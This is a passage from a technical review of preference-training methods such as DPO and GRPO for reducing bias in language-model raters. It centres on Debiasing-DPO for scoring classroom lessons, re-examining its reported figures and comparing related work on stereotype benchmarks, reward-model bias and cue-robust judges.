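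If w₂ is too small, training may still favour the constant answer. If it is too large, training approaches ordinary fine-tuning, which gives the model no specific reason to ignore the cue and also teaches it the experts' mistakes. Nam and Demszky set w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0.1, but the SFT term still pushes harder on log-probabilities than the DPO term. With a β of 0.1, the DPO term initially pushes with a strength of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which falls to 0.012 once the margin reaches 2, while the SFT term pushes with a constant strength of 0.1. However, the SFT term acts only on the rating, while the DPO term also acts on the written reasoning.

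Several earlier methods added a similar term, but applied it to the chosen answer instead of a separate correct label. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), a method for machine translation, derived the term from a requirement that the model stay close to the preferred translations, and gave it a weight of 1. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the term. Preference data leave the true reward uncertain, and the term trains the model to do well even under an unfavourable reward that fits the data reasonably well.

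Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested the term on school mathematics problems with Llama-2-70B. After one round of training on the same pairs, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems with the term and 61.8% without it. The chosen solutions became more likely with the term and less likely without it. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone gave 65.2% and made both the chosen and rejected solutions more likely. Pang and colleagues tried weights from 0.25 to 2 for the term and settled on 1. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same loss to reduce sycophancy and reports that it worked better than plain DPO.

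The term isn't always the best remedy for falling probabilities. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that it prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the most dissimilar answers raised the refusal rate further.

In the mathematics experiment, every chosen solution had the correct final answer, so a single SFT term on that solution could both keep its probability up and teach accuracy. In a bias pair, the chosen rating may be wrong, and an SFT term on it would then reinforce the mistake. A term on the expert's label pushes the model towards the right score.

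## Training the teacher-rating models with Debiasing-DPO

Nam and Demszky call their combination of bias pairs and correct labels Debiasing-DPO. They used it to train the two Llama and two Qwen models, and report that on average bias fell by 84% and accuracy rose by 52%. The bias reduction holds for the cue they trained on, but the accuracy gain comes mostly from one model that could barely rank lessons before training.

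### The training procedure

Nam and Demszky split each training lesson into four equal parts because whole transcripts were too long for the hardware. They set aside 669 of the 1,660 lessons for testing, which left at most 991 lessons, or 3,964 parts, for training.

1. The untrained model reads part of a transcript and the rubric, with no cue, and writes its reasoning and a rating. This is the chosen answer.
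2. The same model reads the same prompt with a sentence about the teacher's experience added, and again writes its reasoning and a rating. This is the rejected answer.
3. The DPO loss compares the probabilities of the two answers after the prompt that includes the sentence, with β set to 0.1.
4. Training adds the SFT loss on the expert's rating, with a weight of 0.1 against 1 for the DPO loss.

Suppose the model describes a class discussion as lively and rates it 5. When the prompt adds that this is the teacher's first year, the model writes that the discussion soon loses focus and rates it 4. The DPO loss then trains the model to favour the first assessment over the second whenever the prompt mentions the first year. If the expert rated the lesson 3, the SFT loss pulls the rating down, so the two losses can pull in opposite directions.

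All the training cues were about the teacher's experience. A language model wrote 20 favourable and 20 unfavourable cues, based on examples such as "This teacher has taught this same grade for the past 10 years" and "This teacher is a student-teacher". The other cues from the classroom experiment were used only in testing.

Meta's developers also added a likelihood term to DPO to make Llama 3's training more stable, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024).

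### Butcher's counterfactual DPO

The idea of getting both answers from one model by changing its prompt comes from *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO* (Butcher, 2024). Butcher wanted to change a model's style without asking people which answers they preferred. In one version, the model answers a question twice, once with the question alone and once with an added instruction to show a subtle bias. The first answer is the chosen one and the second is the rejected one. DPO computes the probability of both answers given the question alone, so the model moves away from the biased style in ordinary use.

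In a second version, which Butcher calls instruction negation, DPO computes both probabilities given the prompt that contains the unwanted instruction, so the model learns to ignore it. Debiasing-DPO has the same form, but with a fact about the teacher in place of the instruction.

Instruction negation worked well in small tests on Mistral-7B, each with 1,000 training examples. Butcher had trained one model to leave names out of news summaries, but when a prompt explicitly asked for names, the average number of people and places mentioned rose from 0.20 to 1.78. Training the model to ignore that request reduced the average to 0.32. Another model learned to ignore a request to talk like a pirate, even when he reworded it.

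His results on social bias were weaker. He used BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, where a higher score means less bias. Training the model away from deliberately biased answers raised its score from 61.7% to 66.9%, but telling the original model to be unbiased gave 67.0%. He also tried the reverse, using answers written under that instruction as the chosen ones and plain answers as the rejected ones. This form of counterfactual DPO lowered the BBQ score to 59.4% and damaged the model's general ability, as its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell from 81.8% to 61.4%.

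None of these tests required the model to give a rating. A model that rates every lesson 5 is less obviously broken than one that gives every article the same summary, because each rating looks reasonable on its own.

### Results for the four models

Nam and Demszky compared Debiasing-DPO with three other training methods: SFT alone on the experts' ratings; DPO with the expert's rating as the chosen answer; and counterfactual DPO, which uses the model's cue-free answer as the chosen answer but has no SFT term to keep the model accurate.

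The table gives results for instructional dialogue, the only item with reported results for the trained models. Sensitivity is how much the ratings change with the teacher's experience, and each rating is an average of five answers. "Constant" means the model gave every lesson the same rating.

| Model and measure | Untrained | SFT | DPO, expert labels | Counterfactual DPO | Debiasing-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
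| Llama 3B, sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3B, RMSE | 2.45 | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3B, rank correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Llama 8B, sensitivity | 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Llama 8B, RMSE | 2.46 | 2.17 | 2.93 | 2.48 | 2.20 |
| Llama 8B, rank correlation | 0.08 | 0.29 | constant | constant | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3B, sensitivity | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
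| Qwen 3B, RMSE | 1.71 | 1.67 | 2.93 | 1.63 | 1.49 |
| Qwen 3B, rank correlation | 0.19 | 0.09 | constant | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 7B, sensitivity | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 7B, RMSE | 1.51 | 1.52 | 2.93 | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| Qwen 7B, rank correlation | 0.21 | 0.18 | constant | constant | 0.23 |

SFT alone did not meaningfully reduce the bias. Sensitivity hardly changed in three models and rose from 0.23 to 1.20 in the larger Llama, which also ended up with the best rank correlation in the table, 0.29. Before training, that model responded little to either the lesson or the cue, so SFT may have made it more responsive to everything in the prompt.

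In Nam and Demszky's results, five of the eight models trained with the DPO baselines gave every lesson the same rating: three of the four trained with expert labels in the pairs and two of the four trained with counterfactual DPO. Nam and Demszky write that both baselines collapsed in this way, but the other three models did give different ratings to different lessons. Those ratings were still useless, with rank correlations between −0.08 and 0.08.

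The best evidence for Debiasing-DPO is that it is the only method in the table that reduced the sensitivity of all four models and left each with some ability to rank lessons.

The errors are less encouraging. If a model gives every lesson the rating c, and the experts' scores have mean μ and standard deviation s, then

RMSE² = s² + (c − μ)²

The collapsed models have RMSEs of 1.62, 2.48 and 2.93. If each model repeated one whole-number score for every lesson, and all three were measured against the same expert scores, these values are consistent only if the expert scores have a standard deviation (s) of about 1.02 and a mean (μ) about a quarter of a point from the nearest whole number. Giving every lesson that whole number would produce an RMSE of about 1.06, lower than that of any model in the table.

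RMSE can therefore fall just because a model's ratings have moved closer to the middle of the experts' range. In the smaller Llama, Debiasing-DPO reduced RMSE from 2.45 to 1.23. But counterfactual DPO, which used no expert scores, reduced it to 1.18 and left the model unable to rank lessons.

### Recomputing the averages

Debiasing-DPO reduces bias by similar amounts across the models: 81% in the smaller Llama, 83% in the larger Llama and the smaller Qwen, and 91% in the larger Qwen. The average is about 85%, which matches the reported 84% apart from rounding. These reductions apply to one rubric item out of seven and to the kind of cue the models had trained on. The smaller Llama's remaining sensitivity of 0.15 is statistically significant.

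The 52% improvement in accuracy is an average of four percentage gains in rank correlation.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.21 | 0.23 | 10% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 16% |
| Llama 3B | 0.13 | 0.16 | 23% |
| Llama 8B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 163% |

The gains average 53%, again close to the published figure, but only 16% without the larger Llama. Percentages exaggerate gains that start near zero. Averaging the correlations before calculating the gain gives a rise from 0.15 to 0.21, or 34%.

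If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.08 means that the model puts two randomly chosen lessons in the same order as the expert about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 0.21, this rises to about 57%. For each of the other three models, the improvement is about one percentage point.

Gains of 0.02 or 0.03 could be chance, because the correlations seem to come from about 100 lessons rather than all 669. In this table, Nam and Demszky mark correlations of 0.21 and above as significant, but not those of 0.16 to 0.19. With 669 lessons, a correlation of 0.19 would be highly significant. The cut-off fits a sample of about 100, which is also the most lessons they selected for any one item (50 low-scoring and 50 high-scoring). A correlation from 100 lessons has a standard error of about 0.10, so even the larger Llama's gain of 0.13 is uncertain. The marks aren't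 fully consistent, however, since one correlation of 0.11 is also marked significant, which would take more than 300 lessons.

The starting figures for the smaller Llama may also be wrong. Its untrained RMSE and rank correlation, 2.45 and 0.13, are exactly those of the larger Llama in the paper's main results, where the smaller Llama has 1.51 and 0.19. Averaging five answers can't explain the higher RMSE, because averaging tends to reduce it. If someone copied the wrong model's figures and 0.19 is the right baseline, Debiasing-DPO lowered the smaller Llama's rank correlation to 0.16, and the average gain across the four models is 43%.

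The larger Qwen's error clearly rose, from 1.51 to 1.80, although it ranked the lessons slightly better. Its ratings must have drifted away from the experts' scale. If they all drifted by the same amount, a district could correct them by adding or subtracting a constant, but it would need some expert scores to calculate it.

Even after training, none of these models is a good rater of instructional dialogue. Their rank correlations range from 0.16 to 0.23, compared with 0.27 to 0.30 for the untrained commercial models on the same item. Human observers do better still, at least on other parts of CLASS. *Toward Automated Classroom Observation* (2020) used a different collection of filmed lessons and reports that the rank correlation between two trained observers was 0.48 for positive climate and 0.53 for negative climate.

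### Cues that were not in the training data

A school district can't train a model against every irrelevant fact that might appear in a prompt, so it matters whether the training carries over to cues it didn't include. The next table shows sensitivity before and after Debiasing-DPO, again for instructional dialogue.

| Cue | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal education | 0.94 → 0.12 | 0.62 → 0.00 | 1.17 → 0.39 | 0.94 → 0.16 |
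| Certification | 0.43 → 0.16 | 0.32 → −0.17 | 0.66 → 0.28 | 0.46 → 0.01 |
| Educational attainment | 0.11 → 0.05 | 0.01 → −0.27 | 0.18 → −0.14 | 0.12 → 0.02 |
| Demographic | −0.46 → −0.01 | −0.11 → 0.04 | −0.47 → −0.07 | −0.11 → −0.24 |
| Asker's role | 0.09 → 0.19 | 0.06 → 0.62 | −0.06 → 0.19 | 0.66 → 0.31 |
| Stated rating | 0.22 → 0.38 | 1.32 → 0.50 | 1.22 → 0.92 | 3.22 → 3.83 |

The training carried over well to formal education, where the average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.17, and fairly well to certification. Some of the training sentences went beyond years of teaching and described teachers who had mentored colleagues, written curriculum guides or presented workshops. These resemble qualifications, which makes the transfer less surprising.

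Nam and Demszky report substantially lower sensitivity in 11 of the 12 results for these three credentials, but this count overstates the improvement for educational attainment. The smaller Qwen went from favouring the better-qualified teacher by 0.18 points to favouring the less-qualified one by 0.14, and the larger Llama, which previously had almost no bias, now favours the less-qualified teacher by 0.27. The average size of the effect, ignoring direction, rose slightly from 0.11 to 0.12. A low β allows this kind of overcorrection, though the figures alone can't show that it was the cause.

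Training moved the effect of the demographic cue closer to zero in three of the four models. In the two smallest, the effect shrank by 98% and 85%, more than the effect of experience did. The paper's summary is therefore too pessimistic in describing the training as less effective for demographics. The exception is the larger Qwen, which rated the white woman 0.11 points lower than the minority teacher before training and 0.24 points lower afterwards.

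Sycophancy got worse in five of the eight comparisons. For the larger Qwen, the gap between its ratings when a coach would give the lesson a 7 and when a coach would give it a 1 grew from 3.22 to 3.83 points. The larger Llama became much less responsive to the coach's stated rating but started giving higher ratings to teachers who asked about their own lessons. A district that used these models to check its coaches' judgments could not assume that training on experience had made the models' ratings independent of those judgments.

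Nam and Demszky suggest that facts about experience and credentials affect a model through its estimate of the teacher's competence, while demographics and sycophancy depend on other associations. This explains the credentials and sycophancy results, but not why the demographic effect nearly vanished in two models. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to ignore third-person descriptions of the teacher. Every training sentence printed in the paper begins with "This teacher has", and the demographic cue also describes "the teacher in the transcript", whereas the sycophancy cues are in the first person. One could test this by restating a fact from training in the first person, as in "I have taught mathematics for over ten years".

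A third possibility is that some models began to use a narrower range of ratings. If a model gives nearly every lesson a 4, no cue can move its average far. The larger Qwen still uses a wide range, since a stated rating moves its ratings by almost four points. The smaller Llama might not, since no cue moves its average by more than 0.38 after training and its error is close to what it would get by giving every lesson the same rating.

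The figures for the untrained models in this table also differ from those in the main results. The larger Qwen's sensitivity to a stated rating is 3.22 in this table and 0.77 in the main results, though the model, item and cue should be the same. Averaging five answers shouldn't quadruple the sensitivity. The prompts or settings probably changed between the two experiments, so comparisons within the table are safer than those with the earlier figures.

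### What a replication should fix

The paper's appendix prints the same 20 training sentences as both the favourable and the unfavourable list, so "This teacher has led after-school math clubs for more than a decade" appears as an example of inexperience. This is probably a printing mistake, because the prompt used to generate the second list was for teachers who lack experience. If the models really were trained on these lists, their training included no unfavourable sentences. The pairs would still have been usable, because DPO needs only an answer with a cue and an answer without one. But the fall in sensitivity would then mean that training on praise alone had also made the models less sensitive to a statement that the teacher was new, which would be a more impressive result. Publishing the sentences used in training would show whether this happened.

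SFT used a smaller set of lessons, balanced to match the distribution of scores in the test set. The DPO methods used all the remaining lessons, most of which had middling scores. For three of the four models, Debiasing-DPO also used two passes through its data, because Nam and Demszky found that a second pass sometimes helped. The differences between the columns of the results table therefore reflect the data and the amount of training as well as the method. A fair comparison would use the same lessons and number of passes for every method, and choose the settings on lessons outside the training and test sets.

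Debiasing-DPO combines pairs of written reasoning with an SFT term, and no version uses the reasoning pairs without that term. The SFT term is more likely than the pairs to have kept the models from collapsing and to have produced any gain in accuracy. Hardy and Kim found that, on lessons from the same collection, reasoning models did not agree measurably better with the experts than similar non-reasoning models did, but this evidence is indirect. Training one version without the SFT term, and another with pairs of bare ratings, would show what each part contributes. Varying the SFT weight would also help, because 0.1 is the only value reported.

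All four parts of a training lesson had the same expert score as their label. The CLASS observers had scored each segment separately, and a segment is about a third or a quarter of a lesson, according to Wang and Demszky. If a lesson began with a lively discussion and ended with silent worksheets, the model would learn to give both the same rating for instructional dialogue. The observers' separate scores would be a better target. The models also trained on quarters of lessons and then rated whole ones, a mismatch that a replication with more memory could avoid.

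Results for the other six rubric items would show whether the method works on items whose ratings depend less on discussion or that have only three possible scores. Several training runs for each model would show how much of the variation is due to chance. The spread of the ratings should be reported alongside the sensitivity for every version.

The largest model that Nam and Demszky trained has 8 billion parameters. The results don't show how more accurate models would respond to this training. An open model that already ranks lessons well would be a harder test, because it would have more accuracy to lose.

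## Other training with preference pairs and rewards

Debiasing-DPO is one of several methods that use preferences or rewards to reduce demographic bias. Researchers have tested most of the others on multiple-choice questions or free text, and rarely on scoring documents. The two kinds of test can give different results, because a model may choose fairly between fixed answers but still write differently for different people. The multiple-choice results are more relevant when a model is used to assign labels or scores.

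### Training against stereotyped answers

Many of these studies use BBQ, the set of stereotype questions on which Butcher had weak results. The answer choices for each question are two people or groups and some form of "unknown". *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) gives an example in which parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher. The question is who is a bad preschool teacher, and the right answer is "not answerable". A second version adds that the female teacher has less experience and many negative reviews, which makes her the right answer. Half of the questions are ambiguous like the first version, so a model that always answered "unknown" would score 50% overall and 100% on the ambiguous half.

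*BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024), an early attempt to train against such stereotypes, used about 1,100 prompts, each with a biased and an unbiased answer. The BBQ accuracy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, rose from 50% to 65%. This gain probably overstates the method's benefit, because Allam tried several loss functions and settings and chose the best by its BBQ score. The model may also have learned to answer "unknown" more often. In one training example, the chosen answer is that a nurse's gender cannot be determined, and the rejected one is "she". The only check on accuracy outside the bias tests was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the score rose from 0.42 to 0.45.

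Paraschou and colleagues tested how using DPO to reduce only one bias affects others. They trained three models on 3,847 BBQ questions about gender, pairing the right answer with each of the two wrong ones. The right answer was "unknown" in half the questions and a person in the other half, so neither kind of answer was always preferred. The table gives accuracy before and after training, in per cent.

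| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, ambiguous | 88.6 → 99.4 | 69.6 → 89.4 | 99.4 → 100 |
| Gender, clear | 59.8 → 89.4 | 87.3 → 97.9 | 88.8 → 96.9 |
| Race, ambiguous | 88.7 → 95.3 | 68.5 → 80.1 | 94.8 → 96.3 |
| Race, clear | 62.6 → 88.1 | 95.0 → 98.5 | 91.8 → 93.1 |
| Physical appearance, ambiguous | 88.8 → 77.8 | 57.6 → 43.3 | 88.1 → 85.7 |
| Physical appearance, clear | 47.3 → 72.5 | 68.0 → 88.2 | 66.9 → 75.6 |

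Training on gender also helped with race, but all three models got worse at ambiguous questions about physical appearance. Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability. Averaging the scores on ambiguous and clear questions would have hidden these losses, because the gains on clear questions were larger.

Paraschou and colleagues call this bias spillover, but they measured only accuracy. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question may follow the stereotype or go against it, and a model that errs equally in both directions has become less accurate without becoming more biased. The models may instead have become more likely to name someone. Before training, they did poorly on clear questions about appearance, which Paraschou and colleagues attribute to excessive caution about sensitive subjects. If training reduced that caution, it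 would improve answers to clear questions but make some answers to ambiguous questions wrong.

### A test with word-overlap shortcuts

*C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) combines stereotype questions with the ordinary classification task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer "yes" because the two sentences share many words. For each of 15,388 training examples, GPT-4o wrote reasoning that led to the correct answer, then rewrote it to reach a wrong one through a named shortcut, such as assuming that doctors are male.

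The method scores an answer y by its log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by a constant β. With y as the correct answer, y′ as the biased one and |y| as the answer's length, the loss is

S(y) = (β/|y|) × log π(y|x)

Δ = S(y) − S(y′)

loss = −λ log σ(Δ) + (1 − λ) × max(0, δ − Δ)²

The first term resembles the DPO loss without its reference model, and its push weakens as the margin Δ grows. The second term pushes until the margin reaches δ. If λ is 0.5, δ is 2 and the margin is 1, the first term's push has a strength of 0.13 and the second's has a strength of 1. Both terms depend only on the difference between the two scores, so this loss too can fall while the correct answer becomes less likely.

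On HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading clue, Llama-2-13B scored 95.9% after this training and 57.9% after DPO. Guessing would score about 50%. This is good evidence that training can make a classifier rely less on a known shortcut, although this shortcut is not social.

On BBQ, C2PO scored 97.5% and DPO 50.4%. This result is less informative because Feng and colleagues used only the ambiguous questions, and a model that always answered "unknown" would score 100% on those and show no bias.

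They checked general ability on a smaller model, trained with each of four other methods, with and without C2PO. Adding C2PO raised scores on school mathematics problems by 1.5 to 7.3 points. MMLU scores changed by less than a point with three of the methods but fell from 51.6% to 46.8% with the fourth. All four combinations were more accurate on BBQ than the untrained model, but also more biased. Their bias scores, which add up differences in error rates between groups, were between 6.5 and 8.5, compared with 4.8 for the untrained model. The main comparison, on larger models, has no untrained baseline, so it can't show whether bias fell in those models.

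### Free text and answers to different users

Allam's results on free text were mixed. When Phi-2 continued prompts likely to provoke toxic language, its average toxicity score fell from 0.17 to 0.11. On BOLD, which has models continue neutral openings about various groups, toxicity hardly changed for gender but rose from 0.014 to 0.016 for race and from 0.047 to 0.061 for religion. The slight rise for religion came even though the method had improved multiple-choice answers about religion from 54% to 69%.

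Vijjini and colleagues used DPO against bias towards the person asking. They took ordinary preference pairs, which had nothing to do with bias, and added a random identity to each prompt, as in "I am Muslim". Because the identity was random, it could not help the model predict which answer people preferred. They then measured how much performance varied across 31 identities:

bias = √( average of ‖f(u) − μ‖² )

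Here f(u) consists of accuracy on general-knowledge questions and the rate of refusing unsafe requests for the identity u, and μ is the average of f(u) over all identities. For a version of Mistral 7B, the bias was 3.60 before training, 3.27 after DPO without identities and 3.17 after DPO with them. About three quarters of the small improvement came from DPO without identities.

Prompts reduced the score more. Telling Llama 3.1 8B that its reasoning and safety should not depend on the user's identity cut the score from 3.53 to 1.84, but such prompts often lowered accuracy. The score doesn't reflect that drop because it measures only variation between identities.

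### Reward models and GRPO

DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training and receives a score for each one. The score may come from a reward model trained on people's preferences, or from a rule that gives 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same prompt, and compares their rewards. (The method that Feng and colleagues abbreviate as GRPO is a different one.) If answer i has the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

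Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If four answers to the same prompt earn rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt provide no training signal.

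*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* gives the full objective, which training maximises:

average over i of min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here ρᵢ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it, and "clip" keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising a good answer's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain, which prevents one batch from changing the model too much. The last term penalises moving away from the original model, as in the derivation of DPO.

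A reward model can bring its own bias into this process. Demir and colleagues had one reward model, Skywork, score identical answers to prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. The average reward was 0.24 higher when the prompt mentioned a white person rather than a Black person, and 0.24 higher when it mentioned a man rather than a woman. Both differences are small compared with the gap of 4.36 that *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* reports between the same model's rewards for better and worse answers.

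GRPO cancels a constant advantage of this kind, because adding 0.24 to every reward for a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged. But being scored under the male prompt raised the rewards of answers written for that prompt by 0.38, and those of answers written for the female prompt by 0.09. Half the difference, about 0.15, is a bonus for matching the prompt's gender. This bonus can change which of several answers to the same prompt scores best, so GRPO trains the model to tailor its answers to the prompt's gender. An institution that used the reward model directly as a classifier would compare scores across people, so the constant advantage would matter too.

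### Four ways to compare paired prompts

Demir and colleagues tested whether GRPO widens demographic gaps, and whether comparing the two versions of a prompt prevents this. Of their 2,582 prompt pairs, 1,636 differ in race (Black or white) and 946 in gender. A language model labelled 1,737 pairs invariant, meaning that both versions should get the same answer, as with cooking instructions. In another 379, such as requests for notable male or female filmmakers, the answers should differ. In the remaining 466, the answers may be the same or different.

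They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people, to minimise the model's demographic bias. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on the invariant pairs, with 16 answers to each prompt and Skywork as the reward model. One version used ordinary GRPO, and four others added a comparison between the paired prompts.

Response Matching compares the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts and penalises any difference, including harmless ones such as "he" in one answer and "she" in the other.

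Reward Symmetrization swaps the demographic words in an answer, scores the result under the other prompt and averages the two rewards. This lowers the reward of an answer that scores well under only one prompt. However, an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it still ranks above one with rewards of 5 and 5.

Reward Expectation Matching compares whole groups of answers. If m and m′ are the average rewards under the two prompts, it minimises ½(m − m′)². In practice, each answer's GRPO reward changes by an amount that depends on the gap and on how the answer compares with others to the same prompt. For an answer with reward r under the first prompt, the change is

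−α × (m − m′) × (r − m)

For the second prompt, r′ and m′ replace r and m in the last factor, and the sign is positive. Where necessary, the averages leave out the answer being weighted so that it does not influence its own weight. If α is 0.1 and the averages are 6 for the white prompt and 4 for the Black prompt, an answer that scores 8 under the white prompt loses 0.4, and one that scores 6 under the Black prompt gains 0.4. The method therefore closes the gap partly by discouraging good answers to the favoured group.

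Rewards under different prompts are not on a common scale, so the gap between m and m′ may come from the reward model rather than the answers. The fourth method, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, avoids this by scoring both groups of answers under the same prompt, after swapping the demographic words where needed. It does this under each prompt and penalises both gaps.

### Why the forced choices matter for classifiers

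Ordinary GRPO made the answers more helpful but widened the gaps. It ended with the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and with the lowest accuracy on questions about equal treatment from the benchmark by Wang, Phan and colleagues. The four other methods slowed the growth of the DiscrimEval gap, but none restored the starting model's invariance. Demir and colleagues describe the starting model as invariant but unhelpful.

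The fourth method did best on free text. Three language models scored answers on whether the advice, tone and assumed ability of the reader would stay the same for the other group. On a question about helping a Black or white grandmother choose a health plan, the fourth method's answers scored 95 out of 100, while ordinary GRPO's scored 47. The model trained with ordinary GRPO recommended "culturally competent" support only for the Black grandmother. Response Matching did well on forced choices but much worse on free text, where its answers began alike and then became less similar.

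For a classifier, DiscrimEval is the more relevant test. It measures

log( P(yes)/P(no) ) for one group − log( P(yes)/P(no) ) for the other

with everything else in the prompt unchanged, which is the sensitivity of a yes-or-no classifier on a different scale. Tone and unsolicited remarks don't matter when the output is a single label. The objection to Response Matching largely disappears too, because a label has no pronouns to vary, and equal probabilities for each label are what counterfactual invariance requires. It may therefore be the most suitable of the four for classification, although it would not prevent a constant output.

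Forced-choice tests also gave conflicting results. On BBQ, every version, including ordinary GRPO, was more accurate than the starting model on clear questions and less biased on ambiguous ones. Anyone who tested only with BBQ would have concluded that ordinary GRPO had reduced bias.

Another experiment came closer to ordinary use by mixing the invariant pairs with prompts where the group matters and prompts that mention no one. Demir and colleagues applied Reward Symmetrization or the fourth method only to the invariant pairs. With either method, the DiscrimEval gap grew as much as under ordinary GRPO. The fourth method preserved accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment, but gave fewer correct answers when the groups should be treated differently. None of the experiments measured accuracy on a text-classification task, so they show how training can affect a classifier's bias but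 not whether it would still classify well.

### Judges trained on planted cues

A judge's accuracy can be checked more directly, because each verdict is right or wrong. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* used twelve kinds of irrelevant cue, two of which concern the author's gender and race. For training, GPT-4o wrote additional bad answers with subtle errors and a conspicuous cue. A Qwen model was trained on a few worked examples and then with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for picking the better answer and a deduction for bad formatting. Two reward models were trained to score the better answer above the ones with planted cues.

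The table gives accuracy without and with the test cue, and the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when the cue appeared.

| Judge and training | Accuracy, no cue | Accuracy, cue | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Qwen, GRPO without planted cues | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen, GRPO with planted cues | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen reward model, ordinary training | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
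| Qwen reward model, planted cues | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama reward model, ordinary training | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama reward model, planted cues | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

Training with planted cues made the judges much harder to mislead, but their accuracy on cue-free pairs was one to three points lower than after similar training without the cues. On four general tests of judging, the Qwen judge trained with planted cues scored one to four points below the one trained without them, but still above the untrained model.

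But the trained judges were more accurate with the cue than without it, by five points or more. A judge that ignored the cue would do equally well in both conditions. The trained judges probably learned to count the cue against an answer, because it nearly always favoured the worse answer in both training and the test. None of the 18 untrained judges in the study did better with the cue. The share of correct verdicts lost cannot reveal this problem, because it counts only changes from right to wrong.

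Using a cue in reverse would be especially harmful when the cue is about identity. The training put cues about gender and race in bad answers, but the test put statements like "I am a woman" at the start of good ones. A judge that had learned to distrust such statements would therefore treat women's good answers unfairly. Gender and race make up only 624 of the 4,504 test items, so the overall improvement could hide a worse result on them. Before training, such a statement already overturned 22% of the Qwen judge's correct verdicts for gender and 29% for race. Some of these verdicts may have changed because the added sentence was out of place, which the test can't rule out because it has no neutral sentence for comparison.

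### Making the cue useless

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this reversal. They added claims about majority opinion to multiple-choice questions, with half the claims supporting the right answer and half supporting a wrong one. Neither following nor opposing the majority then helps a model, so it has to work out the answer.

Their GRPO reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and a little for showing the reasoning. When the majority is wrong, a correct answer earns a bonus of γ₁, and following the majority loses γ₁. When the majority is right, a correct answer earns no bonus, and a wrong answer loses γ₂. With two options, opposing a wrong majority therefore earns 1 + 2γ₁ more than following it, and following a right majority earns 1 + γ₂ more than opposing it. The majority cue is neutral only if γ₂ = 2γ₁. If γ₂ is smaller than 2γ₁, a model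 that doesn't know the answer does best by opposing the majority.

The next table gives accuracy for Qwen3-4B on 432 test questions from subjects outside the training data. The last two kinds of cue did not appear in training either.

| Cue | Untrained | SFT | GRPO with balanced cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| Majority is right | 83.8% | 85.2% | 91.9% |
| Majority is wrong | 70.1% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
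| Authority is right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 87.9% |
| Authority is wrong | 73.1% | 74.2% | 75.6% |
| Distraction favours right answer | 78.8% | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| Distraction favours wrong answer | 45.9% | 80.5% | 85.0% |

Accuracy rose even without a cue, and the gap in accuracy between cases with a right majority and cases with a wrong one shrank from 13.7 points to 8.6. The model still leaned slightly towards the majority, so it had not learned to oppose it. With distracting information, however, it now did better when the distraction favoured the wrong answer. Training did not remove the model's preference for the first option.

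Training on both right and wrong majorities was essential. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on wrong majorities, it kept its original choice more often when the majority was wrong (84.2%, up from 63.6%) but less often when the majority was right (71.2%, down from 90.4%). This supports the suspicion that training on one-sided planted cues taught the judges to choose against those cues.

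Balancing should be easy to adapt to explicit social cues, but none of these studies tried it on ratings. One could attach each sentence about a teacher's training equally often to lessons that experts had scored high and low, then reward ratings close to the experts' scores. Using the sentence would not make a model more accurate, and a model that gave every lesson the same rating would receive less reward than one that distinguished between lessons.

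### When one bias replaces another

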